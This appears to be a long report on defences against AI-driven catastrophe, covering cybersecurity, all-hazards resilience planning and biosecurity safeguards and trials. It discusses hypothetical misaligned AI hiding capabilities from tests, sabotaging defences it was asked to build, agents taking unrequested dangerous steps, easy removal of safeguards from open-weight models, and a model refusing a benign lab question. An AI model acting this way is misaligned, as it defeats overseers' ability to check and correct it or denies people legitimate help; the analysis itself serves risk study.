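Computer security is a good test of the claim that defences work against any attacker, because people and AI systems exploit the same flaws. The Singapore Consensus cites a case from September 2025 in which the AI company Anthropic detected and blocked people already using its Claude models to automate cyberattacks. It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which is a strong argument for ordinary security even if more ambitious measures prove impossible.

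Buterin expects AI to favour defenders in the long run. At first, an attacker with a better tool for finding flaws can exploit a lot of old software. Once developers have equally good tools, they can find and remove flaws before releasing their code. AI might also help them prove mathematically that critical software behaves as specified. Buterin accepts that some flaws will remain, since people cannot always say exactly what they want a program to do, and companies will keep writing careless code where security matters little. He thinks developers can overcome these problems in the small amount of code that protects people's lives, though he acknowledges being more optimistic than most security experts.

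Defenders must repair flaws as well as find them. A team that can repair 50 flaws a month can keep up with 40 reports a month. If AI raises the number of reports by 1,000 percent, to 440, the team's backlog grows by 390 a month. An attacker with a similar tool may also find the unrepaired flaws. AI helps this team only if it also speeds up repair, testing and installation.

An AI attacker is also difficult to defend against because the company it attacks may already have given it passwords and permission to change its software, whereas a human intruder usually starts without access. The table shows how this and other differences affect some common defences.

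| Defence | Protection against a human intruder | What an advanced AI system would require |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Makes a stolen password insufficient | The same protection against an outside AI, but tight limits on any AI that has its own login |
| Repairing software flaws | Removes a way in | The same repairs, made before a much faster attacker finds the flaws |
| Dividing the network | Confines a break-in to one part | No AI system with permissions in every part |
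| Offline backups | Let an organisation rebuild without paying a ransom | Backups that no connected system can alter, and clean hardware to restore them on |
| Training staff to spot fraud | Stops many deceptive messages | Approval procedures that still work when a message is completely convincing |

The measures in the middle column are worth having whatever one thinks about superintelligence. Most of those in the last column would also help against human attackers, especially dishonest employees and foreign intelligence services, but they cost more and slow daily work. An organisation that prepares only for ordinary criminals may reasonably decide against them. The overlap between general defences and defences against AI therefore depends, for these measures, on someone paying for a higher standard of security.

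That standard could rise to include hardware, because secure software gives little protection if someone has tampered with the chip that runs it. Buterin therefore wants manufacturers to design critical components so that others can verify them. The same technology could help countries check whether others are obeying a treaty on AI hardware, so the stronger defence would also support an AI-specific measure.

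Several programmes already use AI for defence. In the AI Cyber Challenge, leading AI companies worked with the United States government on systems that secure critical software. Another government project aims to translate programs from C, a programming language prone to memory errors, into Rust, which prevents most of them. Bengio and colleagues note that governments could encourage AI companies to give defenders early or discounted access to new models.

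The value of early access depends on the length of the head start. According to the Singapore Consensus, models that anyone can download are about 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones. A company with early access to a strong new model might use much of that time to repair its software. But the head start does not help against an attacker who steals the advanced model, or against the model itself if it is misaligned. There is also still little evidence of the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report* describes individual successes, such as the Google agent that reportedly foiled an attack, but it does not establish that AI has reduced successful attacks overall.

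### Many small attacks and one very large one

Cyber defence has improved partly because attacks are so common. Transformer's *The quest to build better defenses for AI risks* quotes Bernardi, who is somewhat encouraged by how much adaptation happens naturally. If AI leads to more fraud, more customers will pay for protection, and security firms will grow to meet the demand.

Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told the same publication that this may fail for the worst dangers. Thousands of criminals attempt hacking, so defenders can see patterns and respond before the total damage becomes catastrophic. Very few people try to make a biological weapon, but one success could kill millions.

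Two threats can kill the same number of people on average but give defenders different opportunities to learn. Suppose one threat consists of 1,000 attacks a year, each with a 1 percent chance of killing 10 people. Another consists of one attack a year with a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000. Both kill an average of 100 people a year, but the first produces about ten deadly incidents a year, while the second will most likely produce none for decades and then kill 10,000 people at once.

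Cotra proposes agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as a test showing that an AI system can nearly guide a non-expert through making a weapon. Governments could then act before the first disaster. This might work for misuse, where testers know roughly which abilities to look for, but it is weaker against a misaligned system that recognises tests and hides what it can do.

### Who builds the defences

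The most serious challenge to Buterin's argument is that the AI doing the defending might itself be misaligned. He wants people to have AI systems on their own devices that are loyal to them and can warn them about manipulation. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that in the bad ending of AI 2027, a scenario he co-wrote, nobody learns in time how to make AI loyal to anyone. The misaligned AIs would also design the new medicines, sensors and security software. They could build impressive defences in general while neglecting the few that would stop them.

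Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, suggests that a company could catch this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up their own list separately. If the AI overlooked an excellent idea, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubts that the evidence would be clear enough to act on, because an AI can give reasonable excuses for its priorities and most employees may trust it. The test is most useful while human experts can still judge which defences are good, which is a reason to begin before AI does most of the research.

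They also disagree about how large a lead matters. Kokotajlo accepts that a rival, well-aligned AI could block any particular attack. But he thinks an aligned AI six months behind the leader would probably lose, because the leader could think of something new or sabotage its rival's preparations. Davidson considers six months tolerable, since building factories and other physical equipment takes years even with advanced AI. The answer depends heavily on the kind of attack, because a six-month lead could decide a contest over software but might matter much less if the attacker first had to build an army of robots.

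Having several defenders helps only if they do not fail together. If each of five defensive systems has an independent 10 percent chance of a dangerous fault, the chance that all five have one is 1 in 100,000. If all five run on the same model and share its faults, the chance is 10 percent. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Abram Demski points out that even separate companies train their AIs with similar methods and data. Buying from different suppliers may therefore give less protection than it appears.

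Defensive work can also increase the danger it addresses. Criminals can use the same tools that software companies use to find flaws in their software. Bengio and colleagues warn that research on defensive AI may also speed up offensive AI in ways that are hard to predict. Designing better locks or storing backups offline carries much less of this risk. Funders who worry about AI progress could therefore start with defences that need no new AI capabilities.

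Dependence on AI is a slower problem. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) argue that a company makes society more vulnerable when it spreads AI agents widely, even if it also supplies tools for detecting their failures. Once a hospital relies on an AI system to monitor its network, switching that system off exposes the hospital to ordinary criminals. Simons and colleagues also mention the objection that talk of resilience can shift responsibility for a risk from the companies that create it to the people who must live with it.

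### Whether defences can arrive in time

Even useful defences may come too late. Experts told Transformer in 2025 that most of the measures they had in mind, many of them against pathogens, would take six months to several years to deploy widely. Buterin agrees that many of his proposals look unrealistic on a short schedule in today's world. He relies on advanced AI to speed up their deployment, so his answer again depends on whether people can trust that AI.

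Past behaviour gives some reason to doubt that defences will be ready in time. Replying to Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asked why, before chatbots began causing delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. He added that governments did not invest heavily in fast defences even after Covid-19. To address slow adoption, at least of defences against manipulation, Buterin suggests starting with the people who make the most important decisions. Politicians, civil servants and programmers at key companies could have good defensive tools long before everyone else.

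In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues observe that resilient systems improve through repeated trials, but AI may allow few of them. They therefore treat the cyber threats that followed Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model of 2026, as practice for later generations of AI. Hospitals and banks will probably learn from this practice how to repair software faster and recover from break-ins, but they will learn less about an AI system that they have already put in charge of their defences.

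## The view that all global catastrophes should be handled together

Supporters of general defences ask how an AI system might attack people, then try to block each means of attack. Other researchers start with society's weaknesses, such as small food reserves, fragile power grids and governments that do not cooperate. Many disasters do their damage through the same weaknesses, whether or not anyone intends harm, so these researchers favour finding and repairing the shared ones. They treat AI as one cause of catastrophe among several.

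The two approaches can lead to different spending. A food reserve would come low on a list of defences against a hostile AI because it does not block any attack, but near the top of a list of remedies for shared weaknesses, because asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war can all ruin harvests.

A 2018 collection of papers, many from a conference at the University of Cambridge, set out much of this view. Its introduction, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, observes that earlier research mostly concentrated on "knock out" events such as asteroid impacts and superintelligence. It cites research on mass extinctions suggesting that asteroid strikes and huge eruptions were so destructive only because ecosystems had already lost resilience. If civilisation behaves similarly, its condition when a shock arrives may matter as much as the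 size of the shock. The comparison is weaker for an AI system that adapts to people's defences.

### Classifying disasters by what fails

*Classifying global catastrophic risks*, a paper by Avin, Wintle and colleagues in the collection, describes each catastrophe by the critical system that fails, how the failure spreads across the world, and why people did not prevent or limit it. With a large asteroid, the food system fails because dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, and people cannot prevent this because they lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

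A critical system is one whose disruption beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Avin and colleagues sort these systems into seven groups, from the physical and chemical conditions that life needs, through cells, organs and whole organisms, to ecosystems and human technology. Food supply and healthcare are near the top of this hierarchy. They keep the population at its current size, and a long failure of either could kill more people than the event that caused it.

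Failures spread in three ways. Natural processes such as winds carry dust around the world, human networks such as airlines and the internet carry people and data, and replicators such as viruses and computer worms copy themselves. These can combine, as when an infected passenger boards an aeroplane.

People may fail to stop a disaster because of individual misjudgement, poor cooperation between people, badly run institutions, or problems that no single institution can solve. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident as an institutional failure, because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. A government that both promotes and regulates AI could make the same mistake. The remedy also depends on why prevention failed. Better monitoring of animal diseases might prevent a pandemic that starts in animals, but one that starts with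 a laboratory accident would call for better laboratory safety.

Avin and colleagues apply their scheme to eight scenarios, including a volcanic super-eruption and weaponised AI, but not an AI system that escapes control. They find that asteroids, eruptions and nuclear war could all cause famine by blocking sunlight, so foods that can be produced without sunlight may deserve more attention than they would if only one of these dangers were considered. They add that a measure's priority depends on its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each disaster, as well as on how many risks it helps against.

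### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

In a paper from the same collection, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, as its reprint is titled, borrow a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach that weakness. An earthquake is a hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and building them in an earthquake zone creates exposure. People cannot stop earthquakes, but because the three factors multiply, they can reduce the risk by improving the houses or moving them.

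Liu and colleagues divide vulnerabilities into four kinds according to how they arise:

- People will always be vulnerable to some extent because they need food, air and water.
- Some weaknesses persist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes.
- Others come from careless action, such as security flaws in computer chips that people use all over the world.
- A few are deliberate, as when an intelligence service leaves a flaw in critical software because it hopes to exploit it against a rival.

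The last two kinds bear directly on AI, since an AI system could exploit the same flaws as a foreign government.

Liu and colleagues think research on AI risk has concentrated too narrowly on the alignment of superintelligence. They accept that this work is necessary, but they worry that a simple technical remedy, such as funding AI safety research, may let politicians feel they have dealt with the danger while other routes to disaster remain unaddressed.

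They also give a reason for studying risks together that does not depend on shared weaknesses, which is that reducing one risk might increase another. A specialist in pandemics might see that AI surveillance could catch someone engineering a pandemic, but overlook that it could also help a dictatorship find its opponents, or reveal the position of hidden nuclear weapons and so make deterrence less stable.

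### One AI disaster and one eruption

Suppose an AI system spreads malicious software through a flaw in widely used chips and shuts down power stations and ports. Suppose that, separately, a volcano throws out 1,000 cubic kilometres of ash and rock, the size Avin and colleagues give for a super-eruption. The table applies both schemes to these disasters.

| Question | AI attack on power and ports | Volcanic super-eruption |
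|---|---|---|
| Which critical systems fail? | Electricity and transport, then food supply | Sunlight and harvests, then food supply |
| How does the failure spread? | Software copies itself through computer networks | Winds carry particles around the world |
| Why did people not limit it? | Nobody repaired the flaw, and food reserves were small | Nobody had developed enough resilient foods, and food reserves were small |
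| What is the hazard? | The AI system and its attack | The eruption |
| What is the vulnerability? | Dependence on the same chips and on deliveries that need electricity | Dependence on a few crops that need normal sunlight |
| What is the exposure? | The number of essential systems the software can reach | The amount of farmland that the loss of sunlight affects |

The two disasters have unrelated causes, so repairing chips would not protect a harvest from volcanic dust, and a volcano warning system would not detect malicious software. But once food stopped reaching people in either disaster, governments would need stored food, agreements to share it across borders, and enough public trust for rationing to work.

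Two catastrophes that expose the same weakness may still need different remedies. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, describes how food security researchers distinguish the loss of sunlight from the loss of infrastructure. After an eruption, factories might still have the electricity to make protein from microbes. After the AI attack, those factories might be idle, while crops might still grow but nobody could harvest them by machine.

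Shared measures can reduce risk as much as measures against a single catastrophe, or more, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that over a century the AI attack has a 4 percent chance of happening and the eruption a 1 percent chance, and that either would have a 50 percent chance of causing a global famine. The combined risk of famine is about 2.5 percent. If better reserves and cooperation lower the 50 percent to 30 percent, the combined risk falls to 1.5 percent. Preventing the eruption altogether would lower the risk by half as much, and halving the chance of the AI attack would lower it by the same amount.

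If there is also a 3 percent chance that a superintelligence takes control and kills everyone, regardless of how much food people have stored, the total risk of catastrophe rises to 5.5 percent. Better reserves still remove one percentage point, but this is now 18 percent of the total instead of 40 percent. Alignment work that halved the chance of each AI disaster would remove 2.5 points. How far the risks should be handled together therefore depends largely on how much of the danger from AI comes through weaknesses that also leave people vulnerable to other disasters.

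### Sudden and accumulating AI catastrophes

Some AI catastrophes might start without a single dramatic event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive existential catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe results from a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

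The small harms can compound. Kasirzadeh describes how a local disturbance can spread through connected systems and grow as each failure causes others. A trading error, for example, can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets. If the system is already close to a threshold, even a modest disturbance can make it change abruptly.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imaginary world in 2040. False videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use huge numbers of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and people with little expertise use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and new jobs have not replaced them. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance,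 an unemployed population that distrusts its government may ignore official advice during an epidemic.

Preparedness work can help more here than against a sudden takeover. Many of the harms damage systems that other disasters also damage, such as power grids, public health services and trust in government. People may also have years to notice the damage and repair some of it. And because no single opponent directs the process, strengthening one system does not just lead an attacker to target another.

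The final shock might not involve AI. Kasirzadeh notes that external events could push a weakened world into collapse, and a volcanic eruption might be one of them. Preparing for an eruption would then help prevent a catastrophe that AI had made possible.

Repair can greatly delay collapse in this model. Imagine that a society can absorb 100 units of damage before it collapses. If AI causes 10 units a year and people repair 4, the society collapses after about 17 years. An outside shock of 40 units would destroy it after only 10 years. If people repair 7 units a year instead, those periods double to about 33 and 20 years. But if a superintelligence can inflict 500 units at once, the extra repairs make no difference.

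Nobody knows where such thresholds lie for a real society, and Kasirzadeh does not try to locate them. The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how a collapse might happen but not how likely it is. Ordinary emergency planning can also help a city endure a power cut, but it does little about causes of collapse such as mass unemployment or state surveillance, which call for changes in economic policy and law.

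Slow damage may also weaken preparedness. Liu and colleagues list distrust of government among the weaknesses that undermine disaster response. They also warn that AI-driven unemployment, cyberattacks and propaganda could damage international cooperation so badly that countries could no longer deal with climate change or dangerous biotechnology, let alone AI.

### How closely researchers work together

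If shared weaknesses matter as much as this view claims, one might expect specialists in different catastrophes to read one another's work. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) tested how much this happens in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, the published version of the review that covers food research. They searched the OpenAlex database in July 2024 for documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They then grouped documents that cited many of the same works and removed groups that used the terms in unrelated senses, such as the risk from a patient's illness. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

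The clusters are:

- foundations, meaning the field's basic texts
- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism, the use of technology to overcome human limits
- global resilience and food security
- risk management and mitigation
- reasoning and risk
- emerging biotechnologies

AI receives the most attention, with climate change close behind.

All ten clusters share at least some references, though sometimes very few. The AI cluster overlaps most with the foundations cluster, probably because many of the field's early scholars were especially interested in AI. The food security cluster also has strong links to it. Two groups can cite the same definition of existential risk without using each other's findings, so these links are weak evidence that AI researchers and food researchers work together. The main journals also suggest some separation, since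 *Futures* serves the foundations cluster while *AI & Society* serves the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk.

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and Jehn and colleagues report that most research on it has no such connection to the field. So large a gap, for such an obvious catastrophe, is evidence against the idea that researchers already handle all the dangers together. However, the method misses relevant work that does not use the two search terms, which probably includes much technical research on AI safety and much ordinary disaster planning. Shared citations are also evidence of what researchers read, but not of whether a food reserve or a warning system would help in an AI emergency.

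Official bodies have begun to consider many hazards together. Jehn and colleagues mention a 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years, which RAND's Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center carried out for the United States government. It covered six hazards, including AI. *What could go wrong?*, an article on the website Existential Crunch, describes a 2023 report from the United Nations disaster risk office. That report covered 302 hazards and singled out ten that could escalate into global or existential catastrophes given the right vulnerabilities and exposures. Both show that one organisation can compare very different dangers, but not that the same measures would work against all of them.

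Lack of funding has been an obstacle to joint work. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) was set up to compare risks and find the best ways to reduce them. In its plans for 2019, it reported this comparative work had never received significant funding because donors almost always supported work on a particular risk. AI had become its largest subject, partly at donors' request. GCRI was asking for money at the time, and its account is several years old, but it helps to explain why so few people studied the connections between risks. GCRI did find that lessons from one field could apply to others, and named climate research as an especially useful source of ideas for managing AI.

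### A common plan with an annex for AI

Unlike most disasters, a hostile AI system could interfere with the response, and a plan that suits every disaster may not allow for this. All-hazards planning concentrates on effects that many disasters share, such as power cuts, shortages and overcrowded hospitals. After a flood or an eruption, officials try to reconnect computers and communications as soon as they can. If a hostile AI system is still active on those networks, following the same plan could do harm, because reconnecting them may restore the system's access. Officials who coordinate by email might also reveal their next steps to it.

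People who favour joint planning can reply that a common plan does not have to treat every disaster identically. Its core could set out who is in charge, how to distribute food and how to inform the public, with a separate annex for each hazard. The pandemic annex might cover quarantine. The AI annex might explain when officials should delay reconnecting computers, which means of communication remain safe, and who can confirm that a machine is clean. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argue that researchers can study particular threats without neglecting slower, cascading failures, and they want work on both.

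This reply is convincing for an AI system that can disrupt part of the world's infrastructure but cannot control the response. Most of the common plan would still work, and planners would avoid creating a second system for distributing food or treating the injured. They would still need specialists to write the annex and would have to test it in regular exercises, so joint planning would not remove the competition for money and staff. The exercises would have to include an opponent that interferes with the common core, or officials might discover only in a real emergency that their emergency centre depends on the network they need to disconnect.

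The reply is less convincing for a superintelligence. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that conventional disaster response is inadequate where people have little time to react and no second chance. Liu and colleagues accept that some hazards are so extreme that reducing vulnerability and exposure would hardly help, leaving people to deal with the hazard directly. Their example is a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable, but superintelligence as Yudkowsky describes it would belong in the same class. An annex for such a system could offer emergency staff very little to do once the system was active. The useful instructions would be those that developers and regulators had to follow before anyone switched it on.

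## Disasters caused by AI and by the technologies that lead to it

Many of the catastrophes people fear from AI would take familiar forms, such as disease, nuclear war or a hotter climate. A patient with an engineered virus needs the same treatment whoever made the virus. But to prevent a second outbreak, investigators have to know whether a terrorist, a careless laboratory or an AI system caused the first.

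Suppose a deadly new respiratory virus appears in a large city. A person may have made it with help from AI. An AI system may have arranged its release to serve its own goals. Or researchers may have created it for a legitimate purpose, perhaps with an AI design tool, and accidentally let it escape.

Laboratory accidents have the longest record. According to a *BMJ* article by Chris Baraniuk, cited in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, leaks are not uncommon. Deliberate attacks are much rarer. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim explains that most people do not want to commit terrorism and that few would-be terrorists have the necessary expertise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI will give that expertise to people who already have the motive.

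No public evidence shows that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. The article also describes a danger between an accident and an AI system with hostile goals. An agent with a broad research objective and little supervision might take dangerous steps that nobody requested, because they help with the research.

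### From access to a model to obtaining materials

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra notes that someone with the information for a biological attack would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Defenders can try to stop the attack at each of these stages.

At the first stage, the safeguards are specific to AI. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that block certain questions and answers, and reserve some abilities for vetted users. These limits are weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Guerra's team tested several and found that they were about as capable as the leading models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. Guerra assumes that people will also find ways around the safeguards on closed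 models.

Limits on models can also obstruct honest research. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher asking six models about a laboratory technique used to diagnose infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and an expert judged the best open-weight answers better than Claude Opus 5's. A single question can't show how often this happens, but such a refusal may inconvenience a hospital scientist without stopping an attacker who uses another model.

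The AI systems that matter here include the specialised programs biologists use to predict how proteins behave or to design new ones. These programs normally require expertise. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether AI agents could choose and run them for a user. Many of the seven models scored around 80 percent when asked to name a suitable tool for a given function. All did worse when the question described a realistic project, and most could not run the tools with perfect consistency. The closed models often refused, especially when a task involved viral proteins.

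Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have already used AI to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that killed bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, but RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) treats such work as a warning sign.

An attacker with a design still needs physical materials, and most safeguards from that stage onward are not specific to AI. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer got the sequence from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. They would also hinder an AI system acting on its own, unless it persuaded an approved laboratory to place the order. They do little to prevent accidents, because laboratories that study dangerous viruses usually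 have permission to hold them.

AI could also make ordinary screening of genetic sequences inadequate. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that fixed lists are insufficient if people can easily design new organisms, since a new sequence will not be on any list. Screeners would then have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. CSIS considers designing organisms this easily well beyond current AI but possibly closer than it seems. Screening is a general defence that people may have to build to a higher standard because of AI, like the offline backups and stricter passwords in computer security.

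### How much AI helps a novice

AI does very well on written tests of biology. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. People also do better on such tests when they have AI. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

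But novices using a model sometimes do worse than the model alone. On one widely used virology test, experts averaged 22 percent and novices with AI 28 percent, while recent models alone scored between 55 and 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. None of these results shows whether a person could do the physical work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that modelled the production of a virus. They worked without instructions and had to find suitable materials in an inventory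 that included irrelevant ones.

The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Only 4 of its 77 members completed the core sequence, or 5.2 percent. In the internet group, 5 of 76 did, or 6.6 percent. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order, as the trial team points out in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

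AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 percent range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might reduce successes by about a quarter or more than double them. The trial makes a very large effect from those models unlikely but does not rule out a useful one.

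Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attacker would face additional obstacles. But the trial tested only novices, and someone with biological training might have recognised bad advice. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading AI could do, especially as models improve.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another explanation for the result, which some people had taken as proof that laboratory skill cannot be learned from a chatbot. In one task, 56 members of the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the manual stage could have been 41 percent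 (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56), although people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

The AI models had often given the others wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard in any case, because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills.

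In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that a model would help someone with little scientific background develop a biological weapon. This was a precaution and does not show that the models provide such help.

The developer Reflection has since run a small trial, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), that compared how well a novice could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with its Beam model and with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The trial addressed whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models that people can already download, which is a narrower question than the Hong trial's. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but these are at an early stage, so the effect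 of 2026 models on hands-on work remains largely unknown.

Even good help with individual tasks may not be enough for a complete attack. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives the example of a plan with seven steps that must all succeed, each with a 50 percent chance, so the whole plan has less than a 1 percent chance. If AI raises one step to 90 percent, the plan's chance rises to only 1.4 percent. But if AI raises every step to 70 percent, the plan's chance rises to about 8 percent, roughly ten times the original. The danger therefore depends more on whether AI helps with the whole sequence, including the physical work, than on how well it performs any one part.

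### AI that does the laboratory work itself

An AI system pursuing its own goals would not be limited by a novice's poor manual skills, but it could not do physical work by itself. It would need people to work for it, knowingly or not, or robots that could do the work.

Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. An AI system can therefore direct a great deal of physical work in a laboratory that people have built and stocked for it, but these experiments don't show that it could obtain a laboratory or keep one running in secret.

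AI agents are also still unreliable at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents records from real drug and genetics research and asked them to choose the next experiment. Graders checked each choice against a list of desirable features based on the original laboratory's decision. The choices of the best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, included about 41 percent of these features. One-sentence hints improved the answers, which suggests that the agents had relevant knowledge but did not always use it when needed. The benchmark is a rough guide, because it has only 20 tasks and an unusual choice may sometimes be better than the original one.

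The remedies at this stage overlap only partly. Locks, staff checks and inventories of dangerous materials make theft harder for anyone. Good ventilation and protective equipment reduce accidents. But a robotic laboratory that takes orders from software also needs a way to identify that software, and a person may have to approve unusual experiments. Laboratories had less need of such rules when every experiment required a trained scientist at the bench.

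### Spread and survival

Once a pathogen is spreading, its origin makes little difference to how people should protect themselves. Health services can look for it in wastewater, which carries traces of infection from many people. A test for one known virus will miss a new one, but a laboratory can read all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unfamiliar. Respirators filter the air one person breathes, while ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light clean the air in a room. Vaccines prepare the immune system before infection.

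The effects of respirators and cleaner air multiply. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. One case would then lead to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection alone. If respirators halve transmission, each person infects 1.5 others, and the tenth round has about 58 new cases. If cleaner air then removes 40 percent of the remaining transmission, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. These numbers are invented and depend on people taking both measures from the first day, but the calculation is the same for a natural virus and one designed by an AI system.

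Clean indoor air has an advantage over vaccines because it does not have to match the pathogen. If AI made it easy to produce new viruses, people could install air filters before knowing which virus would come. *Bioweapons*, an online review of the evidence, notes that scientists can now design some vaccines within days. But testing, manufacturing and delivering them takes longer, and a fast-spreading virus may not allow enough time.

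*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes a RAND analysis which concluded that biology currently favours attackers, because a single pathogen that gets past the defences could cause a global catastrophe. Defenders have more money, equipment and freedom to share their findings, but cheaper biotechnology could reduce this advantage.

Finding out who caused an outbreak matters more for preventing another than for treating the sick. Guerra includes it in RAND's strategy because an attacker who expects to be identified may decide not to attack. That could deter a government, and perhaps a terrorist who hopes to survive. Accidents cannot be deterred, but tracing one shows which laboratory needs better safety procedures. The threat of punishment might not deter an AI system, and investigators who traced an outbreak to one would have to find and switch off every copy.

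The table compares the safeguards by the stage at which they act.

| Stage | Main safeguards | Against a person misusing AI | Against an AI system with its own goals | Against a laboratory accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Refusals, filters and vetted access (AI-specific) | Useful until the person finds an unrestricted model | Little use if the system already has the knowledge | None in authorised research |
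| Obtaining materials | Screening of DNA orders (general) | Useful | Useful unless an approved buyer helps | Little |
| Laboratory work | Physical security and safe procedures (general), limits on robotic laboratories (partly AI-specific) | Useful if the work needs a regulated laboratory | Useful while the system depends on such laboratories | Very useful |
| Spread | Wastewater monitoring, respirators, clean air and vaccines (general) | Useful | Useful unless the system interferes or attacks again | Useful |
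| Survival | Refuges and stored food (general) | Useful | Useful only if the system does not hunt for survivors | Useful |

People who work on biosecurity already combine AI safeguards with broader protections against biological threats. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends removing dangerous information from models and filtering their outputs, along with better disease monitoring and checks before DNA synthesis. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant both to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon and to speed up work on medicines and vaccines. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The lab's work could overlap directly with other disaster prevention, since a vaccine developed there would also work in a natural epidemic.

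### Whether AI could use familiar weapons to cause extinction

Most pandemics, even terrible ones, would leave many survivors. RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether AI could use a pathogen, nuclear weapons or deliberate climate change to kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for scenarios that would disprove it. They assessed only whether an AI system could succeed, not how likely it was to try.

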